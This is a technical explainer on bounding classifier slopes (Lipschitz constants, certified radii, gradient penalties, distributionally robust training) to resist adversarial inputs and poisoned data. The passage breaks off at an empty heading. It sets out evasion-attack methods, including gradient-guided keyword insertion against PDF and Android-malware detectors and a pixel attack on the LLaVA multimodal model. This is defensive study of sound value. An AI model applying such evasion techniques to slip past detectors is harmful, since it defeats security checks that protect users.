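# Bounding the slope of a classifier to resist small input changes and a few anomalous data points

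## Why a small change to an input can flip a classifier's decision

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as emails into spam and legitimate mail. Modern classifiers mostly learn to do this from labelled examples. With many of them, someone who can work out how the classifier computes its answer can change that answer by altering the input too slightly for a person to notice. One remedy is to limit how steeply the classifier's internal scores change with the input. A separate practice, which uses much of the same vocabulary, limits how much any one training example can influence the classifier while it learns, so that a few anomalous or malicious examples cannot dominate the result.

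### Scores, margins and slopes

The classifier uses a continuous score function to give each class a score, and it predicts the class with the highest score. The margin is the gap between the highest score and the second highest, and the decision boundary is the set of inputs where the margin is zero.

Two classifiers each take a single number, x, and choose between classes A and B. In the first, A's score exceeds B's by 2x. In the second, it exceeds B's by 20(x − 0.9). At x = 1, both predict A with a margin of 2. As x decreases, the first keeps predicting A until x reaches 0, a change of 1, while the second switches to B at 0.9, a change of only 0.1. The second classifier's margin has ten times the slope, so it reaches zero in a tenth of the distance. The distance to the boundary depends on the ratio of margin to slope, and neither is enough to determine it alone. For example, multiplying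 all of a classifier's scores by ten makes both its margin and its slope ten times larger but leaves the boundary where it was.

Real inputs have thousands of features, and real score functions bend. The input gradient is the list of derivatives of a score, or of the loss (the measure of error that training tries to reduce), with respect to each feature of the input. It gives the direction in which that quantity changes fastest and the rate at which it does so, but only at the one point where someone computes it. A guarantee needs a rate that the function never exceeds anywhere. That is the Lipschitz constant L, the smallest number for which

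|F(u) − F(v)| ≤ L × ‖u − v‖

holds for every pair of inputs u and v, where F is a score and ‖u − v‖ is the distance between the inputs. As Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, set out, L equals the largest size that the input gradient reaches, provided that F is differentiable and the straight line between any two inputs stays inside the region under study. So bounding L and bounding the input gradient everywhere are the same task. Bounding the gradient at the training examples alone is a weaker thing. Once L is known, the margin divided by L, up to a constant factor, gives a distance within which the prediction cannot change.

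The term "Lipschitz classifier" is slightly loose, because a classifier's answer jumps at the decision boundary and a function that jumps has no Lipschitz constant. The term is common shorthand for a classifier whose score function has a Lipschitz constant. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with a bounded slope, uses it this way.

### How the problem came to light

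*Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) dates the earliest work on this problem to 2004, when researchers began to study how spammers might reword messages to get past a learned filter. Those early methods mostly dealt with simple linear filters. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first presented in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) described an attack that works on any classifier with a differentiable score. The attack starts from a malicious input, computes the gradient of the "malicious" score with respect to the input, and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that lowers the score. Whenever the total change exceeds a preset limit, the attack pulls the input back within that limit. It continues past the decision threshold until the score stops falling, because a defender could catch an input that only just crosses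 the threshold by adjusting it slightly.

Biggio and colleagues tried the method on a detector of malicious PDF files that counted occurrences of about 100 keywords in each file. They allowed the attack only to add keywords, because removing content from a PDF tends to break it. A linear support vector machine, a standard classifier whose score is a weighted sum of the counts, almost always failed after 5 to 10 additions. The gradient of a weighted sum is its list of weights, which is the same at every input, so the attack amounted to repeatedly adding the most heavily weighted keyword.

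Neural networks at first looked much harder to evade. Biggio and colleagues traced this to flat regions of the score function, where the gradient was close to zero and the descent stalled. When they added a term that drew the malicious file towards known legitimate ones, the attack could progress again. The gradient at a single point is therefore weak evidence of robustness, because the score can be flat at the input and fall steeply a short distance away.

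Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, independently found the same fragility in image classifiers and named the altered inputs adversarial examples. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would produce a chosen wrong label. For every network and image they tried, they found a change that a person could hardly see. Many of the altered images also caused errors in other networks, including some trained on entirely different images, so the fragility is hard to attribute to the accidents of one training run.

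Random noise is far less harmful than adversarial changes. On handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1, adversarial changes of about 0.06 per pixel drove accuracy to zero, while Szegedy and colleagues still measured 51% accuracy under random noise some sixteen times as large. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes the networks' vulnerability mainly to their largely linear behaviour, and a simple example shows why that might be enough. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of the 784 pixels in a digit image, and every weight is either 0.1 or −0.1. Shifting each pixel by 0.05 in the direction that raises the score changes it by 3.92. Shifting each pixel by the same amount in a random direction typically changes the score by only about 0.14, because the contributions mostly cancel. The slope in the worst direction can be many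 times the slope in a typical random direction, so a classifier can perform well on noisy inputs and still be easy to fool.

Szegedy and colleagues also took the first step towards a remedy. A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which transforms the output of the one before, and the network's Lipschitz constant cannot exceed the product of its layers' constants. They computed upper bounds for the eight weighted layers of AlexNet, a well-known image classifier of the time. The bounds ranged from 2.75 to 11, and their product is about 790,000. Such a large product doesn't prove that adversarial examples exist, because the directions that successive layers amplify most may not line up, and the true constant may be far smaller. Small bounds do rule out adversarial examples, at least for inputs that aren't almost on the decision boundary, where a small change can flip the decision whatever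 the slope. Szegedy and colleagues therefore suggested penalising each layer's bound during training.

Larger models still have this problem. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, attacked LLaVA, an open model that answers questions about images, through its standard image encoder. The attack could change each pixel value by at most 8/255, about 3% of its range. Their strongest attack reduced average accuracy on four question-answering datasets from roughly 55% to zero.

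### The same contrast on a real image

Brau and colleagues measured a real counterpart to the one-dimensional example by mapping how the margin changed around an image for two classifiers. The image came from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The classifiers were ResNet-56, an ordinary image network, and a 1-Lipschitz network, built so that its Lipschitz constant cannot exceed 1. Distances are in the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

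ResNet-56 started with a margin of 10.2 and lost all of it within a distance of about 0.07, an average fall of nearly 150 units of margin per unit of distance. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the change spreads evenly over the image's 3,072 values, each value moves by about a third of one step on the usual 256-step brightness scale. For the 1-Lipschitz network, Brau and colleagues computed a certified radius, meaning a distance within which the prediction provably stays the same, of about 0.24. This is more than three times the distance over which ResNet-56 lost its margin. The margin of a 1-Lipschitz network can fall by at most √2 per unit of distance, so a radius of 0.24 corresponds to a margin of only about 0.34, roughly a thirtieth of ResNet-56's.

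The ResNet's prediction changes at a point 0.07 from the image, whereas 0.24 is a lower limit, in every direction, on the distance to the 1-Lipschitz network's decision boundary. The real boundary may lie further out, so the comparison, if anything, understates the 1-Lipschitz network's advantage. Both distances come from a single image, so they show what can happen but are little evidence about averages.

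### Two gradients and two problems

The discussion so far concerns altered inputs to a trained classifier, but the training data can also be corrupted, by an attacker or by accident. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey by Battista Biggio and Fabio Roli, distinguishes evasion, which is manipulating inputs at test time, from poisoning, which is tampering with the training data. Researchers describe defences against both as limiting "the gradient", but they mean a different gradient in each case.

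Training adjusts the classifier's weights by repeated small steps. At each step it takes the parameter gradient, the derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, averages it over a batch of examples and moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction. The input gradient holds the weights fixed and asks about the input; the parameter gradient holds the example fixed and asks about the weights. A model with one weight w and output wx shows how far apart the two can be. Let the loss be half the squared error, ½(wx − y)², where y is the correct answer. Then

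- the input gradient is (wx − y) × w
- the parameter gradient is (wx − y) × x.

The gradient with respect to the input is the error times the weight, while the gradient with respect to the weight is the error times the input. Suppose that y always equals x in clean data, so the correct weight w is 1, and that training has so far brought w to 0.5. An ordinary example with x = 1 and y = 1 contributes a weight gradient of −0.5, which raises w. An anomalous example with x = 20 and a wrong label of −20 contributes 600, which lowers w by as much as 1,200 ordinary examples would raise it.

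A limit on the size of w would make the finished model less sensitive to its input, but the anomalous example could still decide where within the limit w ends up. Capping each example's parameter gradient at 1 reduces that influence, because the anomaly then counts for no more than two ordinary examples. But the cap doesn't stop w from growing large over many ordinary steps. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2020) named the training-time practice gradient shaping, which means bounding the size of the parameter gradients that single examples contribute and reducing the differences in their direction.

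The word "Lipschitz" is ambiguous in the same way. Brau and colleagues mention a method that constrains a network's Lipschitz constant with respect to its parameters instead of its input, to protect the privacy of the training examples. A method described as having bounded gradients or a Lipschitz constraint may therefore give no protection against adversarial examples, so it helps to check which variable the derivative is taken with respect to.

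### What "robust" and "certified" mean

A classifier is robust at an input, for a perturbation size ε, if no change to the input of size ε or less alters its prediction. A claim of robustness is incomplete without the norm used to measure the change. A prediction is certified if a computation on the actual classifier has proved that it is robust, and the certified radius is the distance for which the proof holds.

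A network may be hard to fool even when nobody has a practical way to prove it. A linear classifier, by contrast, is trivial to certify because a simple formula gives the exact distance from any input to its boundary, but those distances may be tiny, which would make it easy to fool.

Researchers evaluate a classifier on a set of test inputs with known labels. Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed inputs that it classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every perturbation of size up to ε. Certified robust accuracy, or CRA, is the share that it classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. Researchers want to know robust accuracy, but computing it exactly usually takes too long for networks of useful size. Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 test images correctly, an attack limited to ε succeeds on 30 of those, and 50 of the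 others have a certified radius of at least ε. Its clean accuracy is 90% and its CRA is 50%. Its robust accuracy is between 50% and 60%, because a better attack might succeed on some of the ten images that survived this one but lack a certificate.

Much of the work on robustness reports only the upper of those two limits because it relies on adversarial training. In this method, an attack perturbs each training input to raise the loss as much as it can within ε, and training then updates the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed copy. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard formulation, which is to choose the weights that minimise the maximum loss any allowed perturbation can cause. In practice the attack finds only an approximate maximum, so the trained network may still be vulnerable to perturbations the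 attack missed, and the method provides no certificate.

A certificate shows that a prediction is stable, but not that it is correct. If a network confidently classifies a picture of a cat as a dog, a large certified radius guarantees only that the network will also classify every slightly altered version of the picture as a dog. CRA excludes such cases because the testers know the true labels. A user with a new image has no label to check against, and the radius does not indicate whether the prediction is correct.

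## Which slope to bound, and what the bound guarantees

A classifier's slope is the change in its score per unit of distance, so it depends on how we measure distance. Before bounding the slope, we must decide which input changes the classifier has to withstand. An attacker tampering with a photograph can shift every pixel slightly, while one disguising a malicious phone app can usually alter only a few of its properties, but can switch each of those from absent to present. These attacks call for different norms, and a classifier can have a small slope in one norm and a large slope in another.

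### Linear classifiers, where everything is exact

A linear classifier for two classes computes one score, w·x + b, where w·x is the sum of the features, each multiplied by its weight, and b is a constant. It predicts the label +1 when the score is positive and −1 when the score is negative. This score takes the place of the difference between two class scores, so its absolute value is the margin.

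When the input changes by δ, the score changes by w·δ. The largest value of w·δ over all changes of size 1 is the dual norm of w, written ‖w‖_*. This is the classifier's slope, and it is the same at every input. A change of size ε can therefore move the score by at most ε‖w‖_*, and the distance from an input x to the decision boundary is exactly |w·x + b| / ‖w‖_*.

Three norms cover most of the work on this subject:

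- L2 is its own dual.
- L-infinity is the largest change to any single feature. Its dual is L1, the sum of the absolute weights, because the worst change pushes every feature at once.
- L1 is the total change over all features. Its dual is L-infinity, the largest absolute weight, because the worst change puts the whole allowance on one feature.

*Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) likewise describes L-infinity attacks as small changes to all features, and L1 attacks as changes to a few features or, in the extreme, just one.

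With w = (3, 4), b = 0 and the input x = (1, 0.5), the score is 3 + 2 = 5. The distance from x to the boundary depends on the norm.

| Norm of the change | Slope | Distance to the boundary | Nearest boundary point |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | √(3² + 4²) = 5 | 5/5 = 1.0 | (0.4, −0.3) |
| L-infinity | 3 + 4 = 7 | 5/7 ≈ 0.71 | (0.29, −0.21) |
| L1 | 4 | 5/4 = 1.25 | (1, −0.75) |

These distances assume that the features can take any value. If both features had to be non-negative, the only boundary point left would be (0, 0), and the L-infinity distance would rise from 0.71 to 1. Pixel values have similar limits, so a certificate computed without these limits is valid but somewhat smaller than it could be.

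The same formula gives the worst loss. Support vector machines train on the hinge loss, [1 − y(w·x + b)]₊, where y is the correct label and [ ]₊ replaces a negative number with zero. The loss is zero when the score is on the correct side by at least 1, and it exceeds 1 whenever the score is on the wrong side. The worst hinge loss that any change of size up to ε can cause is

[1 − y(w·x + b) + ε‖w‖_*]₊.

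For the input above, with label +1 and ε = 0.9, the worst-case loss is 0 in L1, 0.5 in L2 and 2.3 in L-infinity. So a change of size 0.9 can be harmless, bring the input close to being misclassified, or cause a misclassification, depending on the norm. We can train a linear classifier on this worst-case loss directly, without running an attack.

With many features, the choice of norm can make a large difference. Suppose one classifier has 10,000 weights of 0.1, and another has one weight of 10 and 9,999 weights of zero. Both have an L2 slope of 10. Changing every feature by 0.01, in the direction of its weight's sign, moves the first classifier's score by 10,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10 and the second's by only 0.1. Changing a single feature by 1 moves the first classifier's score by only 0.1 but can move the second's by 10. A limit on the L2 slope therefore doesn't distinguish between them, although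 the first is much more sensitive to small changes across all features and the second to a large change in one.

### When an attacker can alter only a few features

A classifier with one dominant weight is vulnerable to an attacker who can change only a few features. The earlier attack on a PDF filter exploited this by repeatedly adding the most heavily weighted keyword. If every feature is either 0 or 1 and the attacker flips K of them, the score can fall by at most the sum of the K largest absolute weights, which is at most K times the largest. The defender should therefore limit the largest absolute weight.

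Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, applied this to Drebin, a detector of malicious Android apps. Drebin checks an app for each of a long list of strings, such as a request for permission to send text messages or a call to a sensitive system function, and feeds the results to a linear support vector machine. An attacker can safely add many of these strings, for example in code that never runs, but removing them is harder because it can break the app. Demontis and colleagues used the ordinary training objective but constrained every weight to lie between a lower and an upper limit. They chose these limits by simulating attacks on held-out data.

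They tested the result on 121,329 legitimate and 5,615 malicious apps, using 10,000 features and averaging over ten random splits. The attacker knew the exact weights and changed the most heavily weighted features first. At an alarm threshold that 1% of legitimate apps triggered, changing two features reduced the share of malware the ordinary detector caught to 60%. It took 15 changes to reduce the detector with bounded weights to the same level, a factor of 7.5 that the paper rounds up to about ten. Without an attack, the bounded detector caught slightly less malware than the ordinary one.

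The largest weight averaged about 2.5 in the ordinary detector and 0.5 in the bounded one. This comparison proves little on its own, since smaller weights also tend to produce smaller scores. The number of changes an attacker needs is better evidence because it also depends on the margin. With these limits, the tuning procedure allowed larger weights on features typical of malware than on features typical of legitimate apps, so the best attack now mostly removed suspicious features instead of adding benign ones. Removing features without breaking the app is harder than adding them.

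Limiting the largest weight spreads the decision over many features, and Demontis and colleagues note that this sacrifices the short, readable list of decisive features that a sparse model offers. Small changes to every feature can also add up to a large change in the classifier's output. That hardly matters for features that are either present or absent, but it would matter for pixels. No limit on the weights can help once an attacker has changed so many features that the malicious app has the same feature list as a legitimate one, because the weakness then lies in the choice of features.

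### The certificate for many classes

Most classifiers have more than two classes and a score for each. Let F(x) be the list of scores, and let L be the Lipschitz constant of the whole list in L2. A change δ to the input then moves the list by at most L‖δ‖. For the prediction to flip, some rival's score must catch up with the winner's. Suppose the winner falls by a and the rival rises by b. Their gap shrinks by a + b, but the Lipschitz constant requires √(a² + b²) ≤ L‖δ‖. The sum a + b is largest when a and b are equal, and it then comes to √2 × L‖δ‖. The prediction is therefore safe as long as

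‖δ‖ < margin / (√2 × L).

*Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) proves this bound in full. Only the runner-up needs checking, because the same limit applies to every other class and the runner-up's score is closest to the top score. If the two highest scores are 3.1 and 2.4 and L = 1, the margin is 0.7 and the certified radius is 0.7/1.414 = 0.495. An input change of that size could at worst lower the first score by 0.35 and raise the second by 0.35, making both 2.75.

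The factor √2 applies to L2. Brau and colleagues generalize it to other norms, with a factor of 2 for L-infinity and 1 for L1, provided that the same norm measures both the inputs and the scores. In L-infinity, each score can change by the full L‖δ‖ independently, so the gap between them can shrink by 2L‖δ‖. In L1, the two changes together can total at most L‖δ‖. With L = 1, the scores 3.1 and 2.4 give a radius of 0.35 in L-infinity and 0.7 in L1. But a network with L = 1 in one norm will generally have a different constant in another, so these radii and the L2 radius don't describe the same network.

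A somewhat better certificate uses the slope of the difference between two scores instead of the slope of the whole list of scores. If two scores rise and fall together, each may be steep while the gap between them hardly changes. Tsuzuku and colleagues apply this to the last layer of a network, where each class's score is a weighted sum of the preceding layer's outputs. They bound the slope of the difference by multiplying the Lipschitz constant of everything before that layer by the distance between the two classes' weight lists. When two similar classes have similar weights, this bound can be far smaller than √2 × L.

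In every version, the certified radius is proportional to the margin divided by the slope, so lowering the slope helps only if the margin shrinks by a smaller factor. Dividing all the scores in the example by ten divides both the margin and L by ten, so the radius stays at 0.07/(1.414 × 0.1) = 0.495. Reporting that a network has a small Lipschitz constant therefore gives no information about its robustness unless the margins are reported too. Some proposed defences did little more than rescale scores in this way.

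### The slope everywhere, nearby and at one point

L must bound the slope everywhere in the input space, including far from the input in question. Hein and Andriushchenko argue that this is a serious drawback, because an ideal classifier is nearly flat over large regions and changes sharply between them, so its global constant reflects only the sharp transitions. They instead bound the slope within a ball of radius R around the input. For each rival class, they divide the gap between the predicted class's score and the rival's by the largest slope of that gap inside the ball. The certificate is the smallest of these ratios, capped at R because the slope bound holds only inside the ball. They choose the R that gives the largest certificate.

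Suppose the margin at some input is 2, and that it falls by 1 per unit of distance for the first 1.5 units and by 10 per unit after that, so the boundary is 1.55 away. The global constant of the margin is 10, so the global certificate is 2/10 = 0.2, about an eighth of the true distance. Within a ball of radius 1.5 the slope never exceeds 1, which would give a local certificate of 2/1 = 2, but the cap at the ball's radius reduces this to 1.5, which is still nearly all of the true distance.

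The local version is much harder to compute. Hein and Andriushchenko worked it out for kernel methods, which score an input by its similarity to the training examples, and for neural networks with one hidden layer. They report that adding layers rapidly increases the computation required. On the models they covered, their local slopes were up to eight times smaller than the global bounds from multiplying the layers' constants.

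The global constant may not be the main cause of that gap. For a small image classifier trained in the ordinary way, Tsuzuku and colleagues computed an upper bound on L that was about 40 times the steepest gradient they could find anywhere. Using the steepest gradient near each image instead gained a factor of only 1.13, and a factor of 1.82 still separated the result from the smallest change that an attack needed. The search may have missed steeper gradients, so 40 may overstate the error in the bound, but most of the looseness seems to have come from multiplying layer constants together. The median certified radius was 0.012, while the median successful attack had size 0.97. When they trained the network to take its bound into account, the factor of 40 fell to 1.42 and the median certified radius rose to 1.02, so the looseness depends partly on the network as well as on how the bound is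 calculated.

It is tempting to avoid all this and simply measure the gradient at the input, which takes a single computation. But a flat spot can lie next to a cliff, as the attacks on early neural networks showed. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, make precise what else one needs to know. They work with the margin of the correct class over its strongest rival and derive two lower limits on the size of a successful attack, one from global and one from local information:

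- The L-bound is margin / L, where L is the Lipschitz constant of the margin. (The √2 disappears because L here already refers to the difference between scores.)
- The local bound guarantees a radius of ε if margin ≥ ε × g + ω(ε), where g is the size of the gradient at the input, in the dual norm, and ω(ε) is the error of the linear approximation.

The gradient predicts that moving a distance ε lowers the margin by at most ε × g, but the true fall may be larger because the function bends. The second term, ω(ε), is the most by which the true fall can exceed this prediction for any change of size up to ε, at any input. Suppose the margin is 2, the gradient is 1 and ω(ε) = ε². Ignoring ω(ε) would give a safe distance of 2, but including it gives the condition ε + ε² ≤ 2, which guarantees only 1. If the gradient at the input were zero, ignoring ω(ε) would give an infinite safe distance, while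 the bound guarantees only √2, or about 1.41. Reducing the gradient from 1 to 0 therefore adds about 0.41 to the guaranteed distance, and any further gain has to come from a wider margin or less bending.

Under the local bound, a large margin, a small gradient and a small approximation error together suffice for robustness. Training on a gradient penalty, which Finlay and Oberman tested, acts directly only on the gradient. Nobody can compute ω exactly for networks of practical size, and Finlay and Oberman could not compute L exactly either. They estimated both by sampling many inputs, recording the largest values and fitting a statistical distribution of extremes. The resulting radius is a reasoned estimate, not a certificate, because a steep region that the samples missed would invalidate it. A product of layer constants, by contrast, never underestimates the maximum slope, though it often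 greatly overestimates it.

### How one penalty covers small shifts and a few outliers

So far, each input has had its own allowance ε. We can also set one allowance for the whole data set and let an adversary decide how to divide it among the inputs. This connects resistance to small changes with resistance to a few anomalous points.

The technique is regularisation, which adds a penalty on the size of the weights to the training loss. Its usual justification is that it stops the classifier from fitting accidents of the training data. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, showed that for support vector machines the penalty is also exactly a defence against perturbed data. Minimising

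c‖w‖_* + the sum of the hinge losses

gives the same classifier as minimising the worst sum of hinge losses when an adversary may move the training inputs, provided that the distances moved add up to no more than c. The norm in the penalty is dual to the norm of the movements.

Moving one point by a distance d raises its hinge loss by at most d‖w‖_*. The distances add up to at most c, so the total loss rises by at most c‖w‖_* however the adversary splits the budget. The adversary can achieve this maximum by moving only a training point that the classifier already gets wrong. That point's hinge loss is positive and increases linearly as the point moves in the worst direction, so moving it by the full distance c raises the total by exactly c‖w‖_*. With w = (3, 4) and a budget of 0.5 in L2, a point that is wrong by a score of 1 goes from a loss of 2 to a loss of 4.5, a rise of 0.5 × 5 = 2.5.

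The second half of the proof requires a misclassified point, so the equivalence is exact only when no linear classifier separates the training data perfectly. If every point has a comfortable margin, part of the budget adds no loss. In the earlier example, the correctly classified point with a score of 5 would still have a score of 2.5, and a loss of zero, after a movement of 0.5. The penalty is then larger than the actual harm, so it is an upper limit.

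An adversary who can move each of m training points by c can move them by a total of mc, which is m times the movement allowed by a budget of c for the whole set. Xu and colleagues regard the per-point assumption as far too pessimistic for ordinary noise, which doesn't push every point in its worst direction at once. The assumption may be just right for an evasion attacker who can alter every test input, and the penalty then has to be m times larger.

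The result also shows how to choose the penalty. Standard support vector machines penalise the L2 norm of the weights, which suits disturbances that are equally likely in all directions. Demontis and colleagues point out that sparse attacks correspond to L1 disturbances, for which the matching penalty is on the largest weight. The equivalence therefore supports the limits they placed on their malware detector. Xu and colleagues show that if one has a rough idea of how far the data have moved in total, the expected total can serve as c, the strength of the penalty.

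### The same result for any loss with a bounded slope

The argument about budgets doesn't depend on support vector machines. Its general form uses the Wasserstein-1 distance between two distributions of data. Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, explain it as the least effort needed to turn one pile of earth into another, where effort is the amount of earth times the distance it travels. For a data set, it is the average distance that the points have to move. If the loss has Lipschitz constant L_loss with respect to the input, then for every distribution within Wasserstein-1 distance ρ of the data,

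average loss ≤ average loss on the data + ρ × L_loss.

The reason is the same one Xu and colleagues used. Moving a point a distance d raises its loss by at most d × L_loss, and the average of d is at most ρ.

Since only the average movement counts, the same bound covers small changes to every point and large changes to a few. With ρ = 0.1, it holds if every point moves by 0.1 or if 1% of the points move by 10 and the rest do not move. If the loss averages 0.05 on the original data and L_loss is 5, the average loss on the damaged data is at most 0.05 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.55 in both cases. The hinge loss is at least 1 on every misclassified input, so with that loss the classifier gets at most 55% of the damaged points wrong. This guarantee is weak even though ρ seems small, and a smaller slope would tighten it. Unlike the certified radius, it applies only to the set as a whole, not to any particular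 input.

How pessimistic the bound is depends on the loss. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) reports that it is exact for convex losses with a bounded slope, including the hinge loss of a linear classifier, and that the constant for a linear model is again the dual norm of the weights. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nonparametric Regression* (2025) gives conditions that also cover other models. One is that the loss keeps rising at its steepest rate over arbitrarily long distances in some direction. An adversary can then approach the bound by moving a tiny share of the data very far, so the worst case is a few extreme outliers. Where the inputs have limits, as pixel values do, such outliers may be impossible and the true worst case may be milder.

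The Wasserstein-2 distance, which is the root of the mean squared movement, limits long moves more strictly and so permits a gentler penalty. With the same ρ of 0.1, all points may still move by 0.1, but 1% of them may now move by only 1 instead of 10. For losses whose gradient changes smoothly, *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization and Variation Regularization* (2017) proves a bound for this case that replaces the global constant with the root-mean-square input gradient over the data and adds a term that grows with ρ². Finlay and Oberman's local bound has the same structure, combining a gradient at the data with an allowance for curvature. Penalising gradients at the training points is therefore a reasonable defence if all movements are short. A few long movements can reach places where training has not limited the gradient, so defending against them requires a bound on the slope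 everywhere.

### Distant outliers and changed labels

A bounded slope also gives training limited protection against bad data. If someone moves 1% of the training points by a distance of 10, the clean distribution lies within 0.1 of the corrupted one, and the classifier's average loss on clean data exceeds its average loss on the corrupted data by at most 0.1 × L_loss. This guarantee weakens as the outliers get farther away. If the same 1% of points are moved by 1,000, the budget ρ has to be 10, and the bound on the extra loss becomes a hundred times larger. A penalty strong enough to compensate would flatten the classifier until it could barely tell the classes apart.

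The loss must have a bounded slope too. Squared error doesn't, because its slope increases with the size of the error. A budget of ρ = 0.1 allows moving 1% of the points by 10, which raises an average squared distance by 1, or moving 0.01% of them by 1,000, which raises it by 100. Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, note that the worst case is infinite for any loss that grows like a power of the error greater than 1. The hinge loss grows in proportion to the error, so both movements raise its average by the same amount.

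Li and colleagues also stress that the Wasserstein bound covers shifts in the data after training, and takes the training data as its starting point. Outliers already in the training set displace that starting point, and preparing for the worst case around it can increase the harm, because some formulations give extra weight to the most extreme points. *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO* (2023) handles both problems with one enlarged set of distributions, which allows small movements of all the data plus arbitrary replacement of a fixed fraction. It needs assumptions about how widely the clean data spread, because otherwise they could not be distinguished from the replacements. Li and colleagues object that the guarantees from such an enlarged set can weaken as the number of features grows. They treat the two problems separately, using robust estimates of averages to counter the corrupted training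 points and a norm penalty to counter the later shift. For linear models with a convex loss of bounded slope, they prove that the error grows only with the square root of the corrupted fraction, however far away the corrupted points are.

The budget doesn't cover wrong labels. Xu and colleagues let their adversary move inputs but never change a label, and the slope with respect to the input doesn't measure the effect of changing a label. For example, a point with a score of 5 and the correct label +1 has a hinge loss of zero. If someone flips its label to −1, the loss rises to 6, although the input hasn't moved. One could count a flipped label as a movement of some fixed length and include it in the budget, but the rise in loss grows with the score, so no finite length is enough unless the scores are also bounded.

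## Penalising the input gradient during training

For a linear classifier, adding ε times the dual norm of the weights inside the hinge loss gives exactly the worst loss that an input change of size ε can cause. A neural network has no single weight vector to penalise in this way, but near any one input it behaves roughly like a linear function whose weights are the input gradient. The obvious extension is therefore to add a penalty on that gradient to the training loss. This gives no certificate, because training limits the gradient only at the training inputs and only on average. But it works with existing network designs and usually takes less computation than adversarial training.

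### The penalised loss

Write ℓ(x) for the loss at an input x and ∇ℓ(x) for its gradient with respect to x. A small change δ raises the loss by about ∇ℓ(x)·δ. To the same approximation, the largest rise that any change of size ε can cause is ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖_*. Training therefore minimises the average over the training examples of

ℓ(x) + λ‖∇ℓ(x)‖_*,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = ε, this is the linear estimate of the worst loss within ε. Adversarial training aims at the same worst loss but searches for the perturbation, usually with several gradient steps per image. The norm has to match the threat, so the penalty uses the L1 norm against L-infinity perturbations and the L2 norm against L2 perturbations.

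Many implementations use the square of the norm, (λ/2)‖∇ℓ(x)‖_*². Finlay and Oberman derive this form from an adversary who may make a change of any size, but with a term proportional to the square of that size subtracted from the loss the adversary maximises. Squaring gives more weight to the inputs where the loss is steepest. An image with a gradient of size 10 adds as much to the penalty as a hundred images with a gradient of size 1, whereas without squaring it would add as much as ten. Squaring also changes the scale of λ, so a value that suits one form doesn't suit the other.

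### One training step

Backpropagation, the standard way to compute derivatives in a network, works backwards from the loss through each layer. An ordinary training step does this once, to find how the loss depends on the weights. The penalty requires more, because training must also know how the input gradient depends on the weights. Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun solved this in the early 1990s with double backpropagation, which they introduced to make networks generalise better, long before anyone worried about adversarial examples. One step goes as follows:

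1. Run the input forward through the network and compute the loss.
2. Work backwards to the input to get ∇ℓ(x), keeping a record of every operation.
3. Compute the norm of ∇ℓ(x), multiply it by λ and add it to the loss.
4. Work backwards from this total to the weights, passing through the operations recorded in step 2 as well, and update the weights.

The one-weight model from earlier has output wx and loss ½(wx − y)². When w = 2, x = 1 and y = 1, the error is 1, the loss is 0.5 and the input gradient is the error times the weight, which is 2. With λ = 0.1, the squared penalty is 0.2. Without the penalty, the derivative of the loss with respect to w is 1. The derivative of the input gradient with respect to w is 2wx − y = 3, so the penalty adds 0.1 × 2 × 3 = 0.6. The total is 1.6, so training lowers w faster than it would without the penalty.

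The rate of 3 is a mixed second derivative, taken once with respect to the input and once with respect to the weight. Software can compute such derivatives for large networks, but it has to keep the whole first backward pass in memory, and some operations don't support second derivatives. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, found that double backpropagation slightly more than doubled the training time per batch.

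Finlay and Oberman avoid the second derivatives by measuring the slope with two nearby values of the loss. They compute the input gradient, scale it to length 1 to get a direction d, and from then on treat d as a constant. They then move the input a short distance h along d and use

((ℓ(x + hd) − ℓ(x)) / h)²

in place of the squared gradient. This expression contains only ordinary losses, so one ordinary backward pass gives its derivatives with respect to the weights. The step needs two such passes in all, one to the input and one to the weights. In the example, with their setting of h = 0.01, the loss rises from 0.5 to 0.5202. The estimated slope is 2.02 instead of 2, and the penalty adds 0.61 to the derivative instead of 0.60.

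The small excess occurs because the loss curves upwards between the two points. The shortcut therefore penalises a little curvature along with the slope, which Finlay and Oberman consider an advantage. For L-infinity threats, they replace d with the signs of the gradient's entries, scaled to length 1, so the expression approximates the squared L1 norm up to a constant factor. The shortcut was about 10% faster than double backpropagation on networks sized for handwritten digits and about 50% faster on networks for CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, training on four graphics cards took 33.9 hours with the stronger penalty and 20.3 hours without a penalty.

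### The gradient of the loss and the gradients of the scores

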